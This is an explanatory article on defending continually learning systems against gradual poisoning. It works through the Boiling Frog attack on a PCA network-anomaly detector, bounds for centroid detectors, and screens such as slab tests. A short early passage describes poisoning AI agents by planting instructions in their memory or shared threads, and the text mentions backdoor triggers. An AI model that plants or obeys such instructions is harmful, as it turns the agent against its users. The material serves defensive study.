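# Defending learning systems against gradual poisoning and manipulation

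## What gradual manipulation is and which systems are exposed to it

Gradual poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system that keeps learning while in use. The attacker feeds the system a long run of inputs, each close enough to ordinary data to escape notice, and the effects add up. Spam filters, network intrusion detectors, malware classifiers and chatbots with a memory all take in data from people their operators do not know, so all are exposed to some degree. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first poisoning attacks targeted software that wrote signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and email spam filters, in 2008.

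*Poisoning* means supplying inputs that a system will learn from, in order to change what it learns. A *gradual attack* spreads the poisoning over many small inputs whose effects accumulate. Its effect depends heavily on the *attacker's share*, the fraction of the learner's inputs or sources that the attacker controls. This share can be larger than it looks because an attacker can use *sybils*, fake identities that make one attacker look like many sources. For example, one person with enough email addresses can control a tenth of a site's reviewer accounts. The damage, or *displacement*, is how far the attack has moved the learner from where honest data would have left it.

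Small steps escape detection because most checks compare the present with the recent past. If a network operator investigates any week whose traffic is more than 10% above the week before, growth of 5% a week never triggers an investigation, even though it more than doubles the traffic in fifteen weeks.

### How a system updates, and where it keeps the result

The crudest way to update a model is to replace it at intervals with a new one trained from scratch on a recent window of data. Some systems instead adjust the existing model slightly with each new batch, and may use the model's own predictions as labels when the new data is unlabelled. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists all of these among the methods researchers have tried for intrusion detection.

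Models need retraining because of *concept drift*, genuine change over time in the thing being learned. The statistical make-up of network traffic shifts, and an intrusion detector that fails to keep up raises more false alarms and misses more attacks (*Navigating the Latent Manifold*, 2026). Malware changes constantly too. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) ran 400 experiments to compare never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only when a drift detector raises an alarm. Retraining on alarm was far more accurate than never retraining, and only slightly less accurate than retraining on a schedule. Freezing the model, the obvious defence against poisoning, can therefore make it much less accurate. Waiting for a drift alarm may not be safe either, because the detector is often a machine-learning model itself. *Empirical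 Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on these detectors.

Where a system stores what it has learned affects how an attacker can reach it. A classical detector stores it in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A language model also has parameters, which developers may adjust using feedback from users. But an assistant built on a language model may also keep notes in a memory store, and it computes every reply from the text of the current conversation. A false statement planted in the notes or the conversation changes the answers without changing the parameters. We can call all of this the system's "beliefs", meaning only the stored state on which later outputs depend.

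MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, covers both newer routes. An attacker can prompt a model to add instructions or preferences to its memory, or write into a thread whose earlier messages the model reuses. The companion entry, MITRE's *Thread*, points out that planted instructions last longer as models take in longer texts, and that in a shared Slack channel one participant's message can change how an agent treats everyone else.

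### What sets a gradual attack apart

Many poisoning attacks are not gradual. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages that contain a whole dictionary. The victim's filter trains on them as spam, and every ordinary word then counts as evidence of spam. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, found that 101 such messages, about 1% of the training set, made the filter unusable. Such an attack does its damage at one retraining, and anyone who compared the filter before and after would see the change.

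A *backdoor* is harder to detect because the model behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger, a pattern the attacker planted during training. NIST notes that the attacker must therefore control later inputs, in order to present the trigger, as well as training data. The gradual attacks discussed here need no trigger. They change how the model handles ordinary inputs, and in principle a defender can measure that change at any time. The categories can overlap, since an attacker could also plant a backdoor gradually.

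The best way to measure an attacker's share of the data depends on what the attacker controls. A spammer writes whole messages but can send only a limited number, so the natural measure is the fraction of the training set they make up. Someone who pushes traffic through a network adds a little to many measurements but fully controls none of them, and Huang and colleagues argue that the size of the alteration matters in that case. The share also depends on the time window. An attacker who supplies 1% of a year's data, all in one week, supplies about a third of that week's data. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) similarly argues that most standard defences assume a small poisoned fraction, which makes them poorly suited to systems that learn one task after another.

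The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists slow, accumulating poisoning as future work, although a clear demonstration on a simpler kind of model dates from 2008.

### The Boiling Frog attack

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a detector that watches a backbone network for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a victim with traffic. They called the slow version of their attack Boiling Frog, after the folk tale about a frog in gradually heated water.

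The data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes. Every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week, the detector receives the total traffic volume on each of 54 links. It cannot directly observe the 144 *flows* that share these links. A flow is all the traffic from one node to another.

Principal component analysis (PCA) makes those readings manageable. Treat each reading as a point in a space of 54 dimensions. The points do not fill the space, because traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together. PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. On Abilene, four directions capture most of the variation. Any new reading then splits into parts:

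reading = average + part along the four directions + residual

The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. A flood along one flow does not fit the usual pattern, so most of it normally ends up in the residual.

PCA is vulnerable because it measures spread by variance, which squares each deviation from the average and so gives a few large surges a large effect. An attacker who plans to flood a certain flow first sends junk traffic, called *chaff*, along it from a single compromised node. In the most practical scheme, the attacker monitors only the local link. When the link's traffic *x* rises above its average *α*, the attacker adds (*x* − *α*)^*θ* of chaff, where a larger *θ* means a stronger attack. This makes the peaks taller and increases variance along the target flow, so the directions that PCA treats as normal shift towards that flow. When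 the real flood comes, much of it lies along those directions, and too little remains in the residual to cross the threshold.

On clean data the detector missed 4% of simulated floods. In one week of poisoning, adding about 4% more traffic to the links along the target flow doubled that rate, and adding about 10% raised it to 24%. Nelson, who simulated a flood on every flow in every five-minute slot of a test week, reports a somewhat larger effect for the same scheme, with the miss rate rising from 3.67% on clean data to 28% with 10% more traffic. A hypothetical attacker who could see every link and knew the future traffic would have raised it to 38%. Nelson also chose weeks on which the unpoisoned detector did especially well. On clean data it was badly exposed on only two of the 144 flows, both between Chicago and Los Angeles, whereas poisoning lets the attacker choose which flow to target.

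An operator might notice a 10% jump in one week, but retraining lets the attacker increase the dose gradually. Each week's detector learns from the previous week's traffic, after the old detector has removed whatever it flagged as anomalous. The attacker starts with a little chaff, and most of it gets through. The new model fits data that include this chaff, so a slightly larger dose the following week stands out no more than the first one did. The filter meant to keep poison out of the training data has therefore been trained on earlier poison, and no later comparison includes traffic from before the attack. Huang and colleagues conclude more generally that an attacker can use retraining to amplify a weak attack into a much stronger one.

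When traffic on the target links grew by 5% a week, the attacker had about a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Nelson reports that the chance was more than 70% after three weeks at 15% weekly growth, and more than 50% after ten weeks at 2%. At growth rates of 5% or less, the detector consistently rejected about 5% of the chaff. At 15%, it rejected much more at first, but within about a month the rejection rate had fallen to the same level because the poisoned data had corrupted the detector.

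*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes Boiling Frog as an attack that needs significantly less chaff in exchange for running moderately longer. The reduction seems to come mostly from taking smaller steps. Reaching 50% evasion in a single week takes a jump of roughly 18%. Three weeks of 5% growth, if it compounds, raise traffic by about 16% in total, which is not much less.

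The multi-week results come from simulated traffic with stable daily and weekly cycles, because the real Abilene data drifted so much that PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attacker. Nelson argues that stable traffic is the best case for the detector, so an attack that works there should work in messier conditions. That is plausible, but the exact percentages may not carry over, because an attacker has less to gain against a detector that already misses many floods.

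### ANTIDOTE, a robust replacement

Giving PCA more directions did not help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) defends the same kind of detector by changing the measure of spread. It looks for the directions with the largest *median absolute deviation*, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the numbers 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, this is 1. If the 14 is replaced with 1,000, it is still 1, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to about 442. An attacker has to control half the data to move the median absolute deviation without limit.

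ANTIDOTE also centres the data on a kind of median and uses medians to set its alarm threshold. The threshold assumes a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values than the bell curve assumed by the original threshold. Nelson had found that the residuals did not follow a bell curve.

In the single-week tests, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as PCA at any given level of chaff. Overall, it was slightly worse than PCA on clean data but better with 5% chaff. Beyond 20% chaff, PCA was close to random guessing, while ANTIDOTE remained fairly stable.

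In the multi-week tests, when traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, evasion peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because ANTIDOTE rejected more of the chaff as the doses increased. At 1% or 2% a week, it rejected only about 9% of the chaff, and evasion kept rising slowly, although it was still below 20% after ten weeks and seemed to be levelling off. A robust method of this sort works best against an attacker who increases the dose quickly.

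ANTIDOTE also had the advantage of facing attacks designed for PCA. The all-seeing attacker, whose chaff was close to optimal against PCA, was the least effective against ANTIDOTE. Adding chaff of a fixed size at random times was more effective. This shifts roughly half the readings by the same amount, which nearly removes the clean majority that a median relies on. Nelson points out that any method in this family then has trouble telling the original pattern from the shifted one. Nelson left open what the worst attack on ANTIDOTE would be.

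### The order of the defender's work

A defence needs more than a better measure of spread. A sensible first step is for the operator to estimate how far an attacker with a given share of the inputs could move the learner between careful checks, and to use that estimate to decide how much effort the other steps deserve. Next, the operator screens inputs before the system trains on them, as the weekly detector did when it discarded flagged traffic. Boiling Frog shows how much can pass a screen, so the operator also limits how far any one input, update or source can change the model, and combines the contributions by a rule that a minority cannot steer.

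Some slow movement will still get through, as it did under the 1% schedule. To find it, the operator has to monitor the accumulated change against a reference from before the attack began. The operator also has to weigh the risk that a defence that excludes chaff from training will exclude normal growth too, since traffic on a healthy network may also grow by 2% a week. Finally, the operator tests the whole arrangement against an attacker who knows how it works.

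## Estimating how far an attacker can move the learner

The Boiling Frog figures came from tests of one detector on one network's traffic. For a simpler detector, a defender can calculate the worst case directly. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) does this for a method that several intrusion detection systems have used. Most of the argument uses only averages.

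### The detector and the best attack on it

The detector represents each input, such as a request to a web server, as a point in a space with many dimensions. It keeps the average of the points it has learned from, called the *centroid*, and accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed distance *r* of the centroid, so the accepted region is a ball of radius *r*. Each accepted point is added to the average, which moves the ball slightly. A rejected point raises an alarm and does not change the average.

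The attacker has an exploit, a malicious request that currently lies outside the ball, and wants the detector to accept it. The attacker can send new points but cannot alter old ones. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker always knows where the centroid is. This is fairly plausible, because anyone who can listen to the same traffic can compute nearly the same average.

If the average covers *n* points, a new point at distance *b* from the centroid moves the centroid by *b*/*n* towards it. The detector rejects any point further than *r* from the centroid, and a point off to one side moves the centroid partly sideways. The attacker therefore does best by placing the point at distance *r*, exactly in the direction of the exploit, which moves the centroid by *r*/*n*. The detector's boundary moves with the centroid, so the next point can lie slightly further out than any the detector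 would have accepted before. The gain from a step does not depend on the centroid's position, so the attacker loses nothing by taking the largest step every time.

The same attack works outside network security. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) describes it against biometric systems that update a user's stored record with each sample they accept. The attacker submits a series of artificial samples, each just inside the accepted region, until the system accepts the attacker's own biometric as the victim's.

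Displacement is the distance the centroid has moved towards the exploit, divided by the ball's radius *r*. The attack succeeds once the exploit is inside the ball, so the centroid must move by the distance from the exploit to the ball's original edge. An exploit that starts 3 radii from the centroid therefore needs a displacement of 2 radii.

### Memory and forgetting

Suppose first that the detector starts with *n* honest points, never forgets anything, and from then on receives only the attacker's points. The first attack point is one of *n* + 1 in the average, the second is one of *n* + 2, and so on. After *i* attack points the displacement is

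*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Turned round, this says that the attacker needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points. With *n* = 1,000, a displacement of 1 radius takes about 1,718 points, 2 radii take 6,389 and 3 radii take 19,086. Each further radius costs about 2.7 times as much as the one before.

*Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the analysis of this detector to work by Nelson in 2005 and by Nelson and Joseph in 2006. The 2006 paper established that the attack requires exponential effort. According to Kloft and Laskov, it also showed that the effort stays exponential when the attacker has only a limited number of updates.

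A detector that gives all past data equal weight adapts more slowly as the data accumulates. Once it has averaged a million points, it needs another million to move halfway to a new level. Real traffic changes faster than that, so practical systems discard old data or give it less weight.

Kloft and Laskov model forgetting as a window of fixed size *n*. Every time a point enters, something of equal weight leaves. In the version that is easiest to analyse, what leaves is a copy of the current average, so the update is

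new centroid = old centroid + (new point − old centroid)/*n*

Each attack point now moves the centroid by *r*/*n* however long the attack has been running, because earlier points no longer accumulate in the average and dilute the effect of new ones. After *i* attack points, the centroid has moved *i*/*n* radii. Moving a 1,000-point detector by 2 radii takes 2,000 points instead of 6,389. The difference grows with distance, and moving it by 10 radii takes 10,000 points with the window and about 22 million without it.

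The choice of which point to discard matters less than one might hope. Discarding a random point gives an average displacement of *i*/*n*. Discarding the oldest point, as an ordinary sliding window does, is somewhat worse for the defender. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as similar to the simple one, but for the first *n* steps every attack point replaces an honest point from before the attack, so the centroid moves faster than *r*/*n* per step. For *n* = 1,000, the attacker needs about 1,160 points to move the centroid 2 radii.

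A more promising idea is to discard the stored point nearest to the new one, which should preserve variety and make attack points tend to replace each other. Kloft and Laskov simulated this with a window of 100 points and 500 attack points, in 2 to 100 dimensions. Displacement still grew linearly. In low dimensions it was comparable to that of a detector with unlimited memory, but in high dimensions, where intrusion detectors usually work, the attack went faster than against the simple window.

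So forgetting makes the detector more adaptable but less secure, and the length of the window sets the balance. With the simple update above, a detector with *n* = 1,000 has absorbed half of a genuine shift after about 700 inputs. With *n* = 10,000 it takes about 7,000, and the attacker also needs ten times as many points. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, but it only multiplies the attacker's work by a constant, which may not deter an attacker who can easily send many points.

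### When honest data pulls back

An attacker who supplies every input is an extreme case. Usually honest inputs keep arriving and pull the centroid back towards where it started, which protects the detector far better than a long memory does.

Let *v* be the attacker's share, so that each input comes from the attacker with probability *v* and from an honest source otherwise. Assume that honest points are centred on the original centroid, and for the moment that the detector accepts all of them. When the centroid has moved *D* radii, an attack point pushes it forward by 1/*n* radii, while an average honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n*. The expected change per input is

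*v* × 1/*n* − (1 − *v*) × *D*/*n*

The pull grows with distance but the push does not, so the two eventually balance, at *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*). The expected displacement approaches this ceiling and never passes it. An attack that needs more than *v*/(1 − *v*) radii will, on average, fail even if it runs forever. (Kloft and Laskov's published text has this inequality the wrong way round, apparently through a slip.)

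An attacker who sends 5% of the inputs can move the centroid no more than about 0.053 radii on average. With a 20% share the attacker can move it 0.25 radii, and with a 50% share, 1 radius. These limits equal *v*/(1 − *v*), the number of malicious inputs per honest input. The goal of 2 radii, which took 2,000 points under full control, therefore needs a share of at least two thirds, and the attacker has to keep sending two points for every honest one to hold the centroid there.

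The window length *n* affects how quickly the attacker approaches the ceiling, but not the ceiling itself. With *n* = 1,000 and a 5% share, the expected displacement reaches 95% of its ceiling after about 3,150 inputs, of which fewer than 160 are the attacker's. By the same reasoning, a detector that forgets nothing has the same ceiling, but getting equally close takes about 22,000 inputs. Keeping the attacker's share low therefore limits the damage, which a long memory only delays.

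The ceiling is an average, and the actual centroid varies around it depending on where honest points happen to fall. Kloft and Laskov also derive a bound on this variation. For *n* = 1,000 and a 5% share, the standard deviation is at most about 0.024 radii, nearly half the ceiling. An attacker who can see the centroid could wait until chance carries it past the ceiling and send the exploit then, so a defender with a short window needs some margin. The variation shrinks as the window grows. In Kloft and Laskov's simulation with a window of 100,000 points, the displacement followed the formula closely over 500,000 inputs.

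### A guard based on false alarms

The attack becomes easier if we drop the assumption that the detector accepts every honest point. As the ball moves towards the exploit, some honest points on the far side fall outside it, and the detector rejects them. Those points would have pulled the ball back the most, so the attacker can move it faster once they are rejected.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false-alarm rate, meaning the fraction of honest points that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a limit *α*, the operator assumes an attack, reloads a saved model from a safe time and can stop further updates. With this guard in place, the expected displacement is at most

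(*v* + *α*(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − *α*))

This is the earlier ceiling with a larger attacker's share, because every honest point the detector rejects now counts toward that share. The numerator is the fraction of all inputs that are either malicious or honest but rejected, and the denominator is the fraction that are honest and accepted. With a 5% share and a 0.5% limit on false alarms, the ceiling rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. With a 10% limit it would be 0.17, so a loose limit removes most of the protection.

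Ordinary fluctuations would keep triggering a very tight guard, so the detector would hardly ever update. A genuine change in the traffic can also trigger the guard.

The operator also has to know which rejected points were honest, and live traffic is unlabeled. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate confidently before the detector learns from it. The sample needs to be large. With 500 honest requests, a 0.5% limit allows two false alarms but not three, so a single request can decide whether the limit is exceeded.

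### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests to a web server at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany over ten days and drew 2,950 of them as a sample of normal traffic. For malicious traffic, they used 69 attack instances from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

An attacker in this setting can only use points that correspond to requests a server would tolerate. To approximate the point they wanted, Kloft and Laskov joined pieces of normal requests in roughly the right proportions. They could hide the result in the body of a type of request that doesn't need one, because the server ignores the body of such requests.

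In the first test, the attacker controlled all new data, and the detector had 250 training points and discarded the nearest one at each update. The attack moved the centroid at about half the rate of *i*/*n*, mainly because building real requests required approximations. Even so, the attacker had to replace only 2% to 35% of the training points, or at most 88 requests, before the detector accepted the exploit.

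So few requests were enough because the exploits were close to normal traffic to begin with. They lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the ball, which makes the 2 radii of the worked example look generous to the defender. The required share follows from turning the ceiling round:

*v* = *D*/(1 + *D*)

For the 20 exploits, the formula gives critical shares from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov checked both ends of this range by simulation, using the simple window. Against the hardest exploit, the attack succeeded with a 16% share and failed with 14%. Against the easiest, it succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%. Both predictions fall between the failing and succeeding shares, which is good accuracy for a formula derived from such a simple model.

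The tests support the false-alarm guard less strongly. Kloft and Laskov found that a limit of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation, and they treated the 14% and 16% results as tests of the theory under that limit, but the attacker with 16% still succeeded. Reaching an exploit only 0.18 radii outside the ball does not require moving the ball far enough to push out many honest points. The guard keeps the ball from moving indefinitely, but an attacker with a large enough share and a nearby target can succeed before the guard triggers.

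### What the calculation takes for granted

The bounds assume that the initial data is clean. If someone has already poisoned it, the attacker has a head start that the formulas here don't include. The bounds also assume a fixed radius. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption by arguing that operators usually set the threshold by hand, and that a radius that adjusted itself would give the attacker a second thing to poison.

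The ceiling depends most on the mean of the honest data staying fixed. This assumption fits poorly with a windowed detector, which uses a window because the mean does change. If honest traffic drifts towards the exploit, it moves the ball in that direction too, and the attacker has less distance left to cover. The bound with the false-alarm guard also requires honest data to be symmetric along the direction of attack, so that a reset does not itself help the attacker.

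The model also assumes that the attacker's inputs are spread evenly at random, but a real attacker can bunch them. Suppose the window holds 1,000 points and the attacker supplies 100 of 2,000 inputs, a 5% share. If those 100 arrive in a row, they move the centroid by 0.1 radii, almost twice the ceiling for a 5% share. Honest data soon pulls the centroid back, but the exploit may only need it to be displaced briefly.

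Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, extend this kind of analysis to an attacker who watches the learner and chooses each poisoned input in response. Their method gives an upper limit on the long-run average damage from any such strategy. In principle it applies to any learner that updates one input at a time, but so far they have made the calculation practical only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers. They choose the learner's settings to minimize the sum of its expected error without an attack and a weighted version of this upper limit. A defender could choose a window length in a similar way.

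Bose and colleagues' estimator of an average is essentially the windowed detector above, with a learning rate in place of 1/*n*. However, they let the attacker choose from a fixed set of inputs, while Kloft and Laskov's accepted region moves with the centroid. If that region stayed where it started, the average displacement could not exceed *v* radii, and even an attacker who supplied all the data could never move the centroid more than one radius. A fixed region would also stop the detector from following honest traffic very far.

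### Estimating the attacker's share

To use any of this, a defender needs an estimate of *v*. Counting the attacks that the detector catches cannot provide one, because the inputs that poison the learner are the ones the detector accepts. It is more useful to calculate the share of inputs an attack would need, then judge whether anyone could plausibly supply it.

The required share depends on the inputs that the system must never accept. The defender measures how far each known exploit lies outside the ball and computes *D*/(1 + *D*) for the nearest one. With a 0.5% limit, the false-alarm guard lowers the critical share from 5.5% to about 5.0% for the easiest web exploit, and from 15.2% to about 14.8% for the hardest. It is wise to set the share lower still, to allow for chance and for unknown exploits that may lie closer than the known ones.

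The share of traffic an attacker can supply depends on how much honest traffic the site receives. The Fraunhofer server in Kloft and Laskov's data received about 14,500 requests a day. The easiest exploit needs 5.8 malicious requests per 100 honest ones, or roughly 840 a day, which is about one every 100 seconds. The hardest needs about 2,600 a day. A single ordinary computer could send either amount. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating enough traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site. That may be true of a very busy site, but their data suggest it is not true of smaller ones.

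Daily averages can also mislead when the window covers only a few hours. The attacker can work at night, when honest traffic is light and the same number of requests makes up a larger share. The defender should compare the most that one party could send with the least honest traffic that arrives over a similar period, and check for bursts separately.

For systems that learn from user feedback, Bose and colleagues interpret the share as reflecting a small fraction of adversarial users in a large population. This interpretation works if all users contribute equally. If 1% of users are malicious and each submits ten times as much feedback as an honest user, they supply about 9% of it, and sybils can raise the figure further. The relevant share is the fraction of updates that the attacker can influence after any filtering and limits the operator applies.

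## Screening each input before the system learns from it

An operator can reduce the attacker's share of the training data by refusing suspicious inputs before the system trains on them. A screen scores each input and discards it if the score passes a cut-off. The ball in Kloft and Laskov's detector is a simple screen, because the detector learns only from points within a distance *r* of the centroid. Other screens measure different things, but all compare the new input with some reference, and how well they work depends heavily on whether the attacker can alter that reference.

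### Distance tests and slab tests

Spam filters and malware classifiers learn from examples that carry one of two labels. A distance test computes the average of each class and discards any example that lies too far from the average of the class on its label. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study this test alongside the slab test, which looks only at position along the line through the two class averages. An example passes if

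distance test: ‖*x* − *μ*‖ ≤ *r*

slab test: |(*x* − *μ*) · (*μ* − *μ*′)| ≤ *s*

where *x* is the example, *μ* is the average of the class on its label, *μ*′ is the average of the other class, and *r* and *s* are the cut-offs. The accepted examples fill a ball in one case and the space between two parallel planes, the slab, in the other.

Suppose the two classes' averages lie 2 units apart in a space of 100 dimensions, and honest examples scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every dimension. These small deviations add up across the 100 dimensions, so a typical honest example lies about 5 units from its average. A distance test that keeps even half of the honest data must therefore allow about 5 units. An attacker can place a falsely labelled example at the other class's average, and it passes because it is only 2 units away. Along the line between the averages,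 however, about 95% of honest examples lie within 1 unit of their own average. A slab that extends 1 unit to either side of the average rejects the false example and loses only about 5% of the honest ones.

The slab test ignores every other direction, so Steinhardt and colleagues use both tests together. Both tests assume that each class clusters around a single average, and they need clean, correctly labelled data at the start to compute the averages and set the cut-offs.

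How well this works depends on the data. The combined screen, given the true class averages, was tested on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Adding poisoned images equal to 30% of the clean set never raised the error above 4%. On IMDB film reviews, adding poisoned reviews equal to 3% of the clean set raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so an attacker has many ways to create poisoned reviews that pass the screen.

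One response is to measure distance in a smaller space. CADE, one of the malware drift detectors that Yang and colleagues attacked, trains a neural network to represent each file with fewer numbers, keeping files of the same class close together. Larger alterations generally made malware better at fooling the classifier, but beyond a certain size they also moved it away from the average of harmless files, and CADE flagged it. Another detector, Transcendent, measures distance from the boundary between the classes. Transcendent misses some alterations that CADE catches, because a file can be far from the harmless average and still be well on the harmless side of the boundary.

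### Density and spectral tests

Averages describe some data badly. If a server is busy on weekdays and quiet on weekends, its average traffic may not resemble either. A density test instead flags an input when few earlier inputs lie near it. Kloft and Laskov point out that estimating density reliably in many dimensions takes a lot of data, although a screen only has to decide whether a point falls in a sparse region. The test can only catch poisoned inputs that fall where legitimate data is rare. The stored inputs it uses for comparison must also be clean, because an attacker who can add to them can gradually fill in a sparse region.

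Spectral tests, such as the PCA detector on the Abilene network, use the directions in which data varies most. Another version finds the direction of greatest variation within a batch and discards the examples furthest out along it, on the theory that a group of similar poisoned examples stretches the batch in their direction. This can work without a clean reference set if most of the batch is unpoisoned. But the poison has to make up a noticeable part of the batch, and an attacker who contributes three examples in every thousand may hardly stretch it.

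Grouping similar examples has worked well on fixed datasets. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) filters recordings of spoken commands, some of which contain a hidden trigger such as a clap or a whistle. In most cases the filter removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings, and it never removed more than 8% of the clean ones. However, a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to make the attack succeed much more often, and in one set of trials a filter that removed 99% of the poisoned recordings still left 54. The number of poisoned inputs that get through can matter more than the percentage removed, especially in a stream where the attacker can keep sending more.

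### Testing what an input does to the model

A screen can also measure how much training on an input increases the system's mistakes. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed such a test, called Reject On Negative Impact, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). For each new message, the test draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from an initial pool. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then counts how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the 50. It repeats this for five different draws and discards the message if the average increase is too large. The training sets are small because the effect of one message is much easier to see among 21 than among 10,000.

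Nelson and colleagues tested this screening on the dictionary attack, in which the attacker's spam contains a whole dictionary. They measured each message's effect on a filter using 50 test messages, about 25 of them legitimate. Adding one attack message to the training data reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognized by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these figures caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

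The test failed against a *focused attack*, which aims to block a particular future message. For example, a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid can send spam containing the rival's name and products. When the attacker sent 300 such messages and guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter changed its classification of 60% of targets. These messages have little effect on how the filter classifies other mail, so the test couldn't detect them. The method needs a clean, correctly labelled pool that resembles whatever the attacker wants to affect, and an operator often doesn't know what that is. It also requires several extra rounds of training per input, which takes little compute for a word-counting filter but a lot for a large neural network.

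Testing a whole batch at a time takes less computation. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* does this for a system that learns a series of tasks. The system saves its weights, trains on the new task and measures how far the weights have moved, including more and more layers of the network in the measurement. If the distance grows faster than it did for one task known to be clean, the system restores the saved weights and skips the task. This method needs only one clean task for comparison, but it could also reject a clean task that requires unusually large changes. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) also computes a detection score for each task, because poisoning often doesn't show up in overall accuracy.

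### When screens work in online learning

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, worked out when screens can stop an attacker who knows exactly what they accept. Their learner is a logistic regression classifier, which has one weight per feature and updates after every example:

new *θ* = old *θ* + *η* *y* *x* / (1 + e^(*y* *θ*·*x*))

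Here *θ* is the list of weights, *x* the example, *y* its label (+1 or −1) and *η* the learning rate. The number multiplying *y* *x* is always positive, so each example moves the weights in the direction *y* *x*. The attacker's influence on the weights therefore depends on which values of *y* *x* the screen accepts.

Suppose the attacker wants to move the weights to a particular target, such as the exact reverse of the honest classifier. Wang and colleagues call the problem *easy* for the attacker if the screen accepts short vectors *y* *x* that point straight towards the target. The attacker then sends one after another, and each closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The problem is *hard* if all accepted vectors lie in a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no point in the target's direction. No number of poisoned examples will then reach the target.

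In the intermediate case, the screen accepts vectors in the direction the attacker needs but rejects short ones, and the difficulty of the attack varies widely. Wang and colleagues give an example with a single weight that starts at 0.5, a target of 1 and a learning rate of 1. An attacker free to choose the size of the example needs only one, of size 1.63. If the screen accepts only examples of size 10, the attacker needs at least 8, and at size 20 at least 551. Larger examples change the weight less here because the classifier is already confident about them and barely updates. At size 2.5, the weight jumps past the target to about 1.06 and can't return. Wang and colleagues count this case as impossible, though the attack would succeed if the attacker only wanted a larger weight.

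They apply this analysis to four defences:

- **A limit on the length of *x*** is always easy to beat, because it accepts short vectors in every direction. A tighter limit slows the attack but also discards honest data.
- **Independent labelling**, where the attacker supplies the example but someone else labels it, can be easy or hard. If the correct labels follow a straight boundary through the origin, no correctly labelled example pushes the weights the wrong way across that boundary, so the attacker cannot reverse the classifier.
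- **The distance test** is easy to beat once the ball around either class average reaches the origin. It is hard if both balls are small enough to stay on the wrong side for the attacker.
- **The slab test** is also easy to beat if either slab contains the origin. If neither does, and the averages lie on opposite sides of it, every accepted example pushes the weights the right way along the line between the averages.

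The 100-dimensional example shows why the slab has the advantage. If the origin is halfway between the averages, it is 1 unit from each. A distance test that keeps half of the honest data needs a radius of about 5, so its ball contains the origin and the attack is easy. A slab that extends slightly less than 1 unit to each side keeps nearly 95% of the honest data and excludes the origin.

Wang and colleagues tested all of these defences except independent labelling, for which they lacked suitable labelling functions. They used breast-cancer records with 9 features, IMDB reviews reduced to 100 features, and two sets of 784-pixel images, one of handwritten 1s and 7s, the other of bags and sandals. The attacker added 80 to 200 examples to the end of the stream. With loose cut-offs, the attacks usually came close to reversing the classifier. The slab test could stay in the hard regime while keeping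 70% to 80% of clean examples, a wider safe range than either of the others had.

In a more realistic experiment, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions and tried to cause errors throughout. The slab test again did best on all four datasets. Cut-offs that kept 70% or 90% of clean examples mostly gave the fewest errors, since tighter cut-offs also discarded clean examples that the classifier needed.

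The damage an attacker can do also depends on how difficult the learning task is. With one feature and a clear division between the classes, clean data repairs the damage quickly. Wang and colleagues prove that, in this case, an attacker who adds 10% as many examples as there are clean ones can cause errors on no more than 10% of the clean examples, even if the only screening is a length limit. With 10,000 features and clean examples that each carry information about only one of them, clean data repairs the damage very slowly, and the same attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

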